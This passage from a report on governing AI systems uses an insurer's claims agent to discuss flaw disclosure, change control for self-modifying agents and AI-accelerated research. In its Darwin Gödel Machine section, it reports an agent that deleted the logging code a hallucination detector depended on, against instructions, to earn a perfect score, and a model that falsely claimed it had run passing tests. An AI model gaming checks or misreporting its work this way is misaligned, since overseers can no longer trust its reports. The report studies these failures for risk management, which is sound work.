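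*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a separate process for such cases. It defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour that falls outside a model's stated intent and scope, whether or not it affects security. The vendor would publish the intent and scope in an extended model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. An independent panel would settle disputes between the vendor and the person reporting the flaw. Software would rerun the reported examples, and keep rerunning them in case a later version brought the flaw back.

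The panel would often have to decide a statistical question, because everyone expects models to make some mistakes. One spam email in an inbox doesn't show that a spam filter is flawed, and even thousands may be within its normal error rate. A simple method of getting any email past the filter would be worth reporting, as would some single errors, such as Google's image software labelling a Black person as a gorilla. The proposal's weak point is that vendors write the model cards, and a vendor that promises very little will have few flaws by this definition. The insurer could reduce that problem by writing its own statement of intent for the claims agent, with a maximum rate of false promises.

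Vendors' policies in 2025 fell well short of this. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18 per cent mentioned AI issues in their policies. Among companies that supply models, 8 per cent had no channel. All nine policies that took a position on unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, but only three of 11 accepted jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its built-in restrictions) and one of seven accepted hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These numbers are small, but some vendors gave reasons: the behaviour was expected, they could not reproduce it consistently, or they could not fix it directly.

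Piao and colleagues also describe the opposing view that a leak should be treated the same way whatever mechanism caused it. Of 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid for them on the same scale as for other flaws. That approach works for conventional harms, such as stolen data, but does not help with the content problems that made up most of the public incidents in the study.

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a more recent attempt to improve reporting, describes a fragmented system in which a person who finds a flaw may have to contact several providers, because the same flaw often affects models from each of them.

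In *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, Ayala and Garcia (2025) found that 49.5 per cent of severity-rated vulnerabilities in AI projects remained unfixed after disclosure, while 99.7 per cent of those in other projects had a fix. They take this as a sign that AI flaws are harder to patch.

The preliminary study's data do not show that learned behaviour is the cause. The most common type of flaw, at 11.3 per cent, was path traversal, in which an attacker uses a crafted file name to reach files outside the permitted folder. Programmers have known how to prevent this for decades. The study also took its 6,427 reports from a single platform, huntr, which pays people for finding flaws in open-source software. The non-AI reports date from September 2021 to September 2023, and the AI reports from then until February 2025, after huntr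 had changed owners and specialised in AI. The AI projects therefore had less time to make repairs, and the platform's practices may have changed.

A safer conclusion is that many open-source AI projects are slow to fix ordinary code. That still matters to organisations that use them, especially as 44.4 per cent of the AI flaws with CVE identifiers were missing from the National Vulnerability Database. A scanner that relies on the database would not find those flaws. The backlog may well grow, since participants at a July 2026 forum of the CVE Program (2026) reported that AI flaw-finding tools were adding to the work of checking and fixing flaws.

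### Conventional software cannot be fully tested either

Defenders of existing frameworks can fairly reply that no one tests a large conventional program exhaustively. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need almost 585 years. Cattell and colleagues accept that makers cannot remove every vulnerability before release, which is why disclosure procedures exist. Some conventional programs also behave differently from run to run, for instance when two processes try to use the same file at once. The 3/*n* bound applies to them too if the tester knows nothing about the code.

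Usually, though, the tester knows something about the code. In the payroll program, the same overtime rule applies to every figure above 40 hours, so a test at 45 hours is good evidence about 46 and 52. Testers choose a few cases on each side of a boundary and assume the code handles the rest the same way.

Kelly and colleagues' results show how risky that shortcut is with a model. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four questions, it usually failed on just one and got the other three right on every run. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of the question. The models failed that version in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three versions in 11 of 324. The researchers had checked that all four versions required the same reasoning. A tester who tried one of the easier versions would have had little warning about the hard one.

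Repairs differ for the same reason. After a programmer corrects the overtime rule, colleagues can read the new line and see which other parts of the program use it. If the insurer's provider retrains the model to stop one kind of false promise, the insurer can confirm that the old examples now pass, but it has to sample again to learn whether other letters have become worse. When errors are random and the insurer can tolerate some of them, this is more of a familiar kind of work. Testing is not enough when a single failure would be intolerable or when claimants are looking for failures. The insurer then needs a limit that does not depend on the model, such as a line in the payment system that rejects any unapproved payment above $5,000. A programmer can read that line and test it at $5,000 and $5,001.

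## Controlling change in a system that alters itself

The insurer's test of its $5,000 limit stays valid until somebody edits that line of code. Its test of 3,000 letters can go out of date sooner, because parts of the agent may change even if nobody at the insurer edits anything. How well ordinary change control works on an AI system depends on which part has changed.

### Five ways an AI system can change

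| What changes | Who makes the change | How fast | What record it leaves | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, through retraining | The provider, a firm adapting the model, or a system that learns during use | Days to months, or continuously if the system learns during use | Saved copies of the weights, which nobody can read | Yes, if someone saved the earlier weights |
| Stored memory | The agent, as it works | Seconds, many times a day | The notes themselves, if the system logs them | Partly: staff can delete a note, but not the actions that followed from it |
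| Instructions and tools | Staff, or an agent with permission | Seconds | A readable file, with its history if someone keeps one | Yes, though memories formed under the edited version remain |
| Surrounding code | Programmers, or an agent with permission | Minutes to hours | A line-by-line comparison of versions | Yes, by restoring the old version |
| The whole model, through replacement | The vendor | Overnight, every few weeks or months | A version name or release note, and sometimes nothing | Only while the vendor still offers the old version |

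Self-modification is a change that a deployed AI system makes to its own weights, memory, instructions, tools or code. When a vendor replaces the model, that is not self-modification, but the insurer faces much the same problem because the agent that passed the test is no longer the one writing letters.

Change control works best on code and instructions, which a reviewer can read even if an agent wrote the new version. An agent's memory is harder to control. Suppose the claims agent notes in March that a certain garage sends accurate invoices. By May it has 40 such notes and asks those garages fewer questions before paying them. Each note is sensible and anyone can read it, but together they amount to a list of trusted garages that nobody at the insurer approved.

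Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, calls this pattern compositional drift and considers it a likelier failure in self-modifying agents than a sudden turn to bad behaviour. Tallam divides an agent into layers and gives each a score for how hard it is to govern:

score = rate of change × effect on behaviour × (1 − reversibility) ÷ (visibility + 0.05)

Tallam rates each property from 0 to 1. The agent's written description of its own role changes fastest, but it scores only 0.02 because people can easily read and restore it. Memory scores 0.61, and weights that change during use score 0.90. Tallam chose the inputs by judgement, so the scores illustrate the argument but are not measurements.

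The argument also implies that a late correction may not work, because by then a change in one layer has spread to others. Tallam tested this on GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model. Under the original description, the model was to give careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty. Tallam changed the description to favor quick, decisive answers and let the system store memories of users who rewarded speed. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. At each stage the model answered five workplace questions, such as how to handle a suspicious payment, and a second model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 under the edited description and 5.4 after the restoration. About two-thirds of the increase remained: (5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

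Five questions scored by another model are weak evidence, and a larger pilot did not establish the cause. Tallam asked small models from OpenAI and Anthropic ten questions, three times each, and measured how far the meaning of each answer moved from the original. For the OpenAI model, the distance after the restoration was 0.149, almost the same as the 0.153 produced by the edited description without memories. The memories were 50 unrelated technical questions and answers, so almost any extra text in the input might have had a similar effect. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate the two explanations.

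Neither experiment included a run that both restored the description and cleared the memories. These models keep nothing between calls, so doing both would have given them their original input. As long as the weights have not changed, an organisation can therefore undo this kind of drift by restoring instructions and memory from the same date. It loses any useful notes the agent has made since then and does not recover money the agent has already paid out.

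### An agent that rewrote its own code

The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for almost any real system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Its program started with one simple coding agent, with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the program picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed an improvement and wrote it into its own code. The new version then took a coding test. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive, even when it scored worse than its parent.

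After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a test that uses problems from real software projects, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools, and some made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. When the researchers had the original agent write all the changes instead, progress slowed early, so self-modification seems to have helped. The model's weights never changed, and the experiment did not involve AI training a better model.

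Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer 3.7 left the original agent's score almost unchanged, at 19 per cent, but raised the best rewritten agent's score from 50 to 59.5 per cent. The effect of a new model therefore depends on the code around it, and a vendor that tests a model alone cannot tell each customer how the replacement will affect their system.

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in which the model claimed that it had run tests and they had passed, when it had run none. The agent's code added markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, a detector flagged the model as imitating a tool. After only two modifications in its line of descent, one agent earned a perfect score of 2.0 by deleting the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The detector then found nothing,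 and the model could still invent results. Another agent reached 1.67 by actually reducing the fault. A procedure that approved changes by score alone would have chosen the first agent.

People also learn to satisfy a measure without doing the work, so auditors have long held that nobody should control the records used to judge them. Zhang and colleagues applied part of this rule by keeping the selection procedure out of the agents' reach and hiding the detector's code. They found that cheating was more frequent when they did not hide the code. But agents could still edit the logging code that the detector relied on. The researchers discovered the deletion because they had kept a readable record of every change. They had also run all the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and they found no sign of malicious behaviour.

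Later systems have scored higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists two that reached 56.7 and 78.3 per cent on a 60-task portion of SWE-bench, but they ran on different models, so the scores do not show how much the self-modification methods have improved. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent learn from several past attempts together, including attempts by agents from other lines of descent.

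Change control depends on what self-modifying systems may edit and when. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that can rewrite both itself and the procedure it uses to modify itself. Live-SWE-agent, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own tools during a task, so no one has time to approve a change before the agent uses it. By contrast, *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* reports that AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

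### What one ordinary update can do

Conventional software has changed itself through automatic updates for decades, sometimes with serious consequences. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small file to computers running its Falcon program. The file was live for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1 per cent of the total according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, and disrupted hospitals and airlines.

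CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a definition file that specified 21 pieces of information for one part of the system, when the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch for months because every test and every earlier file accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never tried to read it. The July file required a particular value there, so the program tried to read a 21st item that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

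The file contained settings and no program code. CrowdStrike tested new versions of its code extensively, but it sent these settings out much faster and did not release them in stages. An agent's memory and instructions can also change what a system does while its code stays the same. An organisation that applies change control only to code would miss these changes.

CrowdStrike now sends each new file to a small group of machines first, widens the release if nothing goes wrong, and lets customers choose when and where to accept updates. The same precautions would help with AI systems, for example when a vendor replaces a model. The worst example of a bad automatic change in this section involved a file that people wrote, which gives some support to the view that AI risks are familiar.

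Yet the fault was easier to diagnose and fix because people had written the change. Engineers could find the missing check, and they added it within six days. They also knew what the file was meant to do, so they could tell a fault from an intended effect. An agent can write down a reason for its change, but that reason is only more model output, so the reviewer still has to test whether the change works as described.

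A staged release also works because every machine receives the same file, so a crash on the first thousand machines is a warning about the rest. Copies of an agent that learns from its own work become different from one another. If the insurer ran one copy in each of 20 regional offices, each copy would build up different notes, and a clean check in one office would be weak evidence about the other 19. The number of changes would also make review difficult. If the agents added one note for each of the 5,500 claims a day, and each note took 30 seconds to read, reviewers would spend a total of about 46 hours a day reading them.

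### Approving a change before it happens

Medical regulators faced this problem early, because the maker of an AI device may want to retrain it every few months and a full review of each version would take too long. Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes when it submits a device for review. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

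The plan has three parts, illustrated here with a hypothetical program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. In the description of modifications, the program's maker might propose to retrain it on images from two new types of scanner. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. For example, it might require the retrained program to find at least 95 per cent of the strokes in 2,000 scans that it has never processed. In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits against the risks, such as more false alarms among older patients, and explains how it will reduce those risks.

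The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that a plan may cover both automatic and manual changes, and may let a device adapt differently at each hospital. The device must stay within its intended use, so the stroke program could not start looking for tumours. Changes outside the plan, and most changes to the plan itself, need a new submission. The FDA also recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific modifications, as Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change*. A plan that said only that "the program will improve with experience" would be too vague to qualify.

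The EU AI Act has a similar rule for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Before selling such a system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. A customer who makes a substantial modification becomes the provider and takes on its duties. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that most high-risk systems must comply with the Act from December 2027.

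As an exception, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, doubt that providers can do this for models like the insurer's. They know of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of retraining could change a model's behaviour, and they are sceptical that one will appear soon.

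That objection applies more strongly to the European exception than to the FDA's plans. A manufacturer with an FDA plan tests each new version before release and can discard one that fails, so it does not have to predict how the retrained program will behave. The plan still depends on the quality of the test, which may miss problems nobody thought to measure. A provider relying on the European exception has to determine the change in performance beforehand, and if the system learns continuously, there may be no separate version to test.

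*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, shows how unclear it is what counts as a substantial modification. (Apple and Microsoft, both members of the centre, were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series.) In one example, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring program, and the program's accuracy changes significantly. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on how broadly the vendor wrote the original assessment, which gives vendors a reason to write it broadly. In another example, a hospital uses one system to rate patients' risk before surgery and a second to monitor them afterwards, with alarm settings that depend on the first system's ratings. An approved update makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients. The monitoring system may then perform worse, even though nobody has changed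 it, because its maker validated it on the old ratings.

CERRE recommends leaving routine updates outside the rule, but suggests regulators could require a periodic check on whether many small changes have added up to a large one. For example, if each monthly update raised the insurer's rate of false promises by 5 per cent, an increase too small to detect in a sample of 3,000 letters, the rate would be about 80 per cent higher after a year (1.05¹² ≈ 1.8). Comparing each version with the previous one would not reveal this increase, so the insurer should also compare each version with the one it originally approved.

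### The insurer falls behind

Suppose the insurer's vendor replaces the model on the first of every month, and a full validation takes ten weeks. The insurer starts testing the January version on 1 January and finishes on 12 March. By then the February and March versions have gone live. The insurer then tests the March version and finishes on 21 May, when the May version is in use. The agent handles about 385,000 claims during each validation, and it never runs on a model that the insurer has finished checking.

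The insurer could freeze the model version if the vendor agrees to keep each model available for a year. It could then validate a model for ten weeks and use it for 42, starting work on a successor before the year ends. This would require a full validation about every ten months, which is feasible, but the insurer would give up a year of improvements, including repairs. If someone discovers a phrase that makes the frozen model promise money, the insurer has to block that phrase with its own code or move to a newer model early. Freezing the model also does not stop the agent from adding garages to its list.

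The insurer could accept the monthly versions if it tested each one. Three lawyers could repeat the test of 3,000 letters on each new version in about a week. The insurer could also run the old and new models on the same claims and examine those where the decisions differ, which is close to one of the comparisons Pacchiardi and colleagues propose. This comparison would cost little but would miss mistakes that both versions make.

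A staged release is a useful addition to testing but a poor substitute for it. If the new model handled 1 per cent of claims for a week, it would write about 385 letters. The insurer would notice within hours if the agent had stopped working, but even if all 385 letters were free of errors, it could rule out only error rates above about 1 in 130. The vendor also has to keep the old version running while the insurer tests the new one, so even monthly testing requires a short freeze.

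The remaining option is to limit what may change. The insurer could let the agent store only facts about an open claim, in fixed fields such as the date an invoice arrived, and have ordinary code delete them when the claim closes. This would stop the agent from building up a list of trusted garages. It would have no permission to edit its instructions, tools, code or logs, but it could propose changes for staff to approve. The agent would learn more slowly, and some of its proposals would wait weeks for approval or rejection.

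The insurer should start with these limits, because they cost the least and keep the other test results valid for longer. It can then freeze the model for most of the year and use the one-week test when it needs an urgent repair from the vendor. Changes to instructions and code carry the same risk as before, since the old procedure still covers them. The vendor's model replacements are an amplified risk, because change control works again once the insurer pays for the extra testing and the vendor agrees to wait.

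Retraining the agent every night on that day's claims would create a new risk. To learn what they now learn in a week, the lawyers would have to read 3,000 letters every night, which is 100 hours of work. The insurer could check a smaller sample, but even if 300 letters contained no false promises, there could still be up to 55 a day among all the letters sent. By the time anyone traced one, the model that wrote it would no longer be in use.

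## When AI speeds up the making of its successors

The insurer can freeze its own model for most of a year, but it cannot stop other companies from building better ones, and AI now does part of that work. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research and engineering that produces more capable AI, which then does more of it. Unlike self-modification, which changes one deployed agent, this process produces new models that anyone may be able to rent, including people who want to submit false claims.

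The idea dates from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. For that to happen, each machine's extra ability has to outweigh the extra difficulty of the next improvement, and Good did not show that it would.

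### Three speeds of growth

A simple equation from the economics of growth makes this condition exact:

dA/dt = cA^φ

Here A is AI's ability to do AI research, dA/dt is how fast that ability rises, and c is everything else that affects progress, such as staff and chips. The exponent φ (phi) is the strength of the feedback. If φ is 0, better AI does nothing to speed up research. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

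| φ | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

When φ is below 1, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them, so each doubling takes longer than the last. When φ is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. When φ is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. Real growth can't continue forever, so a limit outside the equation, such as the supply of chips, would stop it first.

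φ is hard to measure because c changes too. AI companies hire staff and buy chips every year, so a company could see steady exponential progress even with φ below 1. The choice of scale adds confusion, because an index that gains ten points a year may be tracking an ability that doubles every year, much as each whole step on the Richter scale means ten times more shaking.

Forethought, a research organisation, describes a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI finds better training methods, data and designs that run on existing chips. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often point to hardware, since better AI cannot build a chip factory quickly. Manufacturing would not limit a software explosion, but researchers would still need chips to test each idea.

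### The slowest part of the work

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the parts of a job that nobody can speed up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If a share *p* of the original work runs *s* times faster, the whole job runs faster by

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a research team spends 50 days writing code and another 50 waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. AI that codes ten times faster cuts the total from 100 days to 55, which makes the whole project 1.8 times faster. A second tenfold improvement in coding would save only another four and a half days. If coding had taken 90 of the original 100 days, the first tenfold improvement would have made the project 5.3 times faster.

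*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* applies the same reasoning to AI that can solve only the self-contained problems people extract from their work. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, lists several things that might remain slow. Training a large model takes months, and building a data centre takes years. Easy ideas run out, and nobody can quickly check whether an open-ended research idea is good. An AI that judges its own work by a substitute measure may learn to exploit that measure.

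There is some evidence for the last of these obstacles. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Amdahl's law explains why partial automation can produce only a small overall speed-up, but it doesn't imply that automation will stay partial. The share *p* rises whenever AI learns to do another part of the job. In the example, raising *p* from 50 to 90 per cent nearly triples the overall speed-up, even though AI works no faster on any single task. The disagreement about an intelligence explosion is therefore largely about whether AI will take over research judgement as it has taken over much of the coding.

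### What counts of code leave out

Most published figures on AI's contribution measure the amount of code written, because it is easy to count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Amdahl's law would give that result if coding made up a little over a third of the work behind a release. Releases are a better measure of finished work, though counting them gives a minor fix the same weight as a major product.

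Counts of pull requests (proposed code changes) have similar weaknesses. If a firm orders its developers to double their output with AI, they can double their pull requests by splitting each change in two. If the share of pull requests that the firm later reverses does not rise, that is some evidence that quality has held up, but the firm reverses only the changes that somebody notices are bad.

AI companies report larger effects. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Some of the increase could be wordier code, or code nobody would have bothered to write by hand. The share of code that AI writes also doesn't measure how much time it saves. If coding took a fifth of the time needed to develop a model, an AI that did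 all the coding instantly would make development only 1.25 times faster.

That arithmetic helps to explain what Google DeepMind reported in October. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (research and development), although AI had automated some parts of the work. According to company figures reported by Huxiu, as of September AI completed 91.3 per cent of code changes, but only 11.9 per cent of pull requests were fully autonomous, meaning that people had given fewer than three rounds of instructions.

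In the other 88 per cent of cases, people set the direction, corrected the AI several times or rewrote important parts, rather than writing everything themselves. The figure measures supervision and is a poor guide to speed, because three instructions might take somebody five minutes or a week.

A month later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The report and the interview are hard to reconcile unless they use different definitions. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which can contribute a lot without measurably changing the overall pace. Incentives may also matter, because a company that reports significant acceleration moves closer to its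 own safety thresholds, while an executive promoting new models has reason to make the technology sound powerful. The October finding deserves more weight because it covers the whole research process, but the company assessed itself.

### Anthropic's measured pace

The most direct measurement comes from METR, which spent months examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research, and saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

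Outsiders can check little beyond the main published measurement, a version of an index that combines many test scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. The missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI and its analysis of bottlenecks. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

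The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its pace. In April, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A useful new technique can speed up progress for a while, whether people or AI invented it. METR thinks that several causes may have started the acceleration at Anthropic, but that AI now accounts for most of what sustains it.

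Doubling the overall pace would require a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

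Finding better algorithms requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of their product, so tripling progress by adding only labour takes nine times as much. Cotra's range therefore becomes four to nine times as much labour. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. To double the company's overall pace, AI would have to let every researcher do about ten days' work in a day.

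Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close, but that agreement is weak support. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the sample size, the framing of the questions and how hard it is for people to judge their own speed. In a METR trial a year earlier, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic never made clear what an earlier claim of a fourfold gain meant.

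The evidence supports a real but uncertain acceleration at one leading company. It does not show that φ is above 1. For φ to be above 1, AI would have to keep shortening the time between improvements even after allowing for new chips and staff, and one year of data from one company is not enough to establish whether it does.

### What forecasters expect

Cotra notes that simply extending Anthropic's trend implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. According to Mowshowitz, the writer Benjamin Todd extended a different trend, in Anthropic's internal data on automation, and projected that the company's research would be nearly fully automated by the end of 2027.

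Mowshowitz also thinks that full recursive self-improvement could arrive in 2027, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

The researcher Ege Erdil argued in 2025 that the wait would be much longer, lasting decades. Erdil reasoned that research needs experiments and computing power as well as clever researchers, so adding AI researchers alone would help less and less.

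Much depends on how far AI's success at tasks with checkable answers carries over to other work, a question that Newsroom America also raises. A computer can check a proof, which gives an AI system immediate and reliable feedback during training, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction is good. METR's result on AI-designed evaluations supports the slower forecasts on this point, at least for current models. But forecasters have recently predicted slower progress than occurred. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

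### A yearly review and an eightfold change

An organisation's yearly review schedule is out of date whichever of these forecasts is right. METR measures how long people take to complete tasks, then finds the longest tasks that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. On METR's original chart, that length doubled every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. At that rate, if the newest model could handle two-hour tasks at one January review, the newest model at the next would handle 16-hour tasks, or two working days of work for a person.

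Most of those tasks involve software, and an eightfold increase in task length does not mean an eightfold increase in risk. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. The four-month figure is still useful for finding entries in a risk register that depend on AI being unable to do something.

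Suppose the insurer rates elaborate fraud on small claims as unlikely because a skilled person would need two days to invent an accident with matching photographs, invoices and emails, which is too much effort for $3,000. That reason no longer holds once a criminal can rent a model that does the work in ten minutes, even if the insurer has frozen its claims agent. The rule that rejects unapproved payments above $5,000 works the same way however capable the claimant's software is.

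The insurer should therefore mark each entry that relies on a weakness of AI and test that weakness directly. Its staff could ask the newest public models to build a false claim and see how far they get. To face no more than one doubling between reviews, the insurer needs to review these entries every four months. If the doubling time fell to two months, that schedule would allow a fourfold change, so a major model release or a surprising test result should also start a review. Barrett and colleagues' limit on how much computing power developers add between rounds of testing also ties testing to the size of the change.

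People who see AI as familiar technology can point to a long history of tools that help to build better tools. Engineers, for example, design new chips on computers that run on older chips. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on an expert workshop that CSET held in July 2025, records both the view that AI in research is a mundane extension of existing software tools and the view that it could lead to rapid acceleration and weaker human control. For the insurer, the "mundane extension" view is close to right so far. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, which is growth of about 1.4 times a year, and yearly reviews were enough. An eightfold change requires more frequent reviews of the same kind, so this is an amplified risk.

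Companies that build the most capable models have a harder problem, because they can use a new model for research before releasing it. Conventional frameworks put most of their checks at release. If a model speeds up work on its successor during internal use, those checks come too late to affect that work.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the US Congress require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model to build the next one, Huxiu reports. Even 90 days might be too short. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on 5 November but concerned models from 15 July, nearly four months earlier. That gap is almost one doubling on METR's original trend.

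### Thresholds in the developers' own policies

The leading developers include thresholds for AI research ability in their safety policies. Under Anthropic's policy of July 2026, as Cotra describes it, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold. The company must observe or expect its capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than more computing power or other resources. Anthropic told investors in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic already has.

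The policy also has an earlier warning threshold. METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed it, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe they posed was low. In the 2025 version of the policy, a comparable threshold for dramatic acceleration required security strong enough to keep states from stealing the weights. Anthropic also expected to need a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

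The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI requires stronger security at this level. A model reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it cuts the time needed to develop a new generation of model to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

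Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical" and "tracked" capability levels. In the September 2025 version, AI would reach one critical level for research if its use substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. It would reach another if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. The framework called for tighter security around the weights at both levels. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews at these levels to large-scale internal use, which partly addresses the problem of checking only at release.

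These thresholds resemble the trip points in functional safety, where equipment must act once a measurement passes a set value, but the measurement here is difficult. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, and METR's plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3 times, so the same evidence can support concluding that the threshold has been crossed or that it hasn't. In IEC's example, the safety valve must open at 2.6 bar. No engineer would approve a gauge as imprecise as METR's estimate, because at a reading of 2.6 bar the true pressure could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.9 bar.

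A safety engineer with such a gauge would set the valve to open well below the dangerous pressure. Likewise, a developer would add security and testing when the upper end of the range reaches the threshold, without waiting for the central estimate to reach it. These precautions would sometimes prove unnecessary, but a company would lose most of the advantage it gains from arguing that the evidence is uncertain. The insurer cannot make these measurements itself, but it can require its vendor to report when a developer announces that a model has reached one of these levels, and treat the announcement as a reason to bring its next review forward.

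## Finding capabilities that no one specified

A developer can report that a model has reached a threshold only if somebody thought to measure the relevant ability. A reviewer can cover nearly everything the payroll program does by checking each function listed in its specification, but no such list exists for the model inside the insurer's claims agent.

### A product without a list of functions

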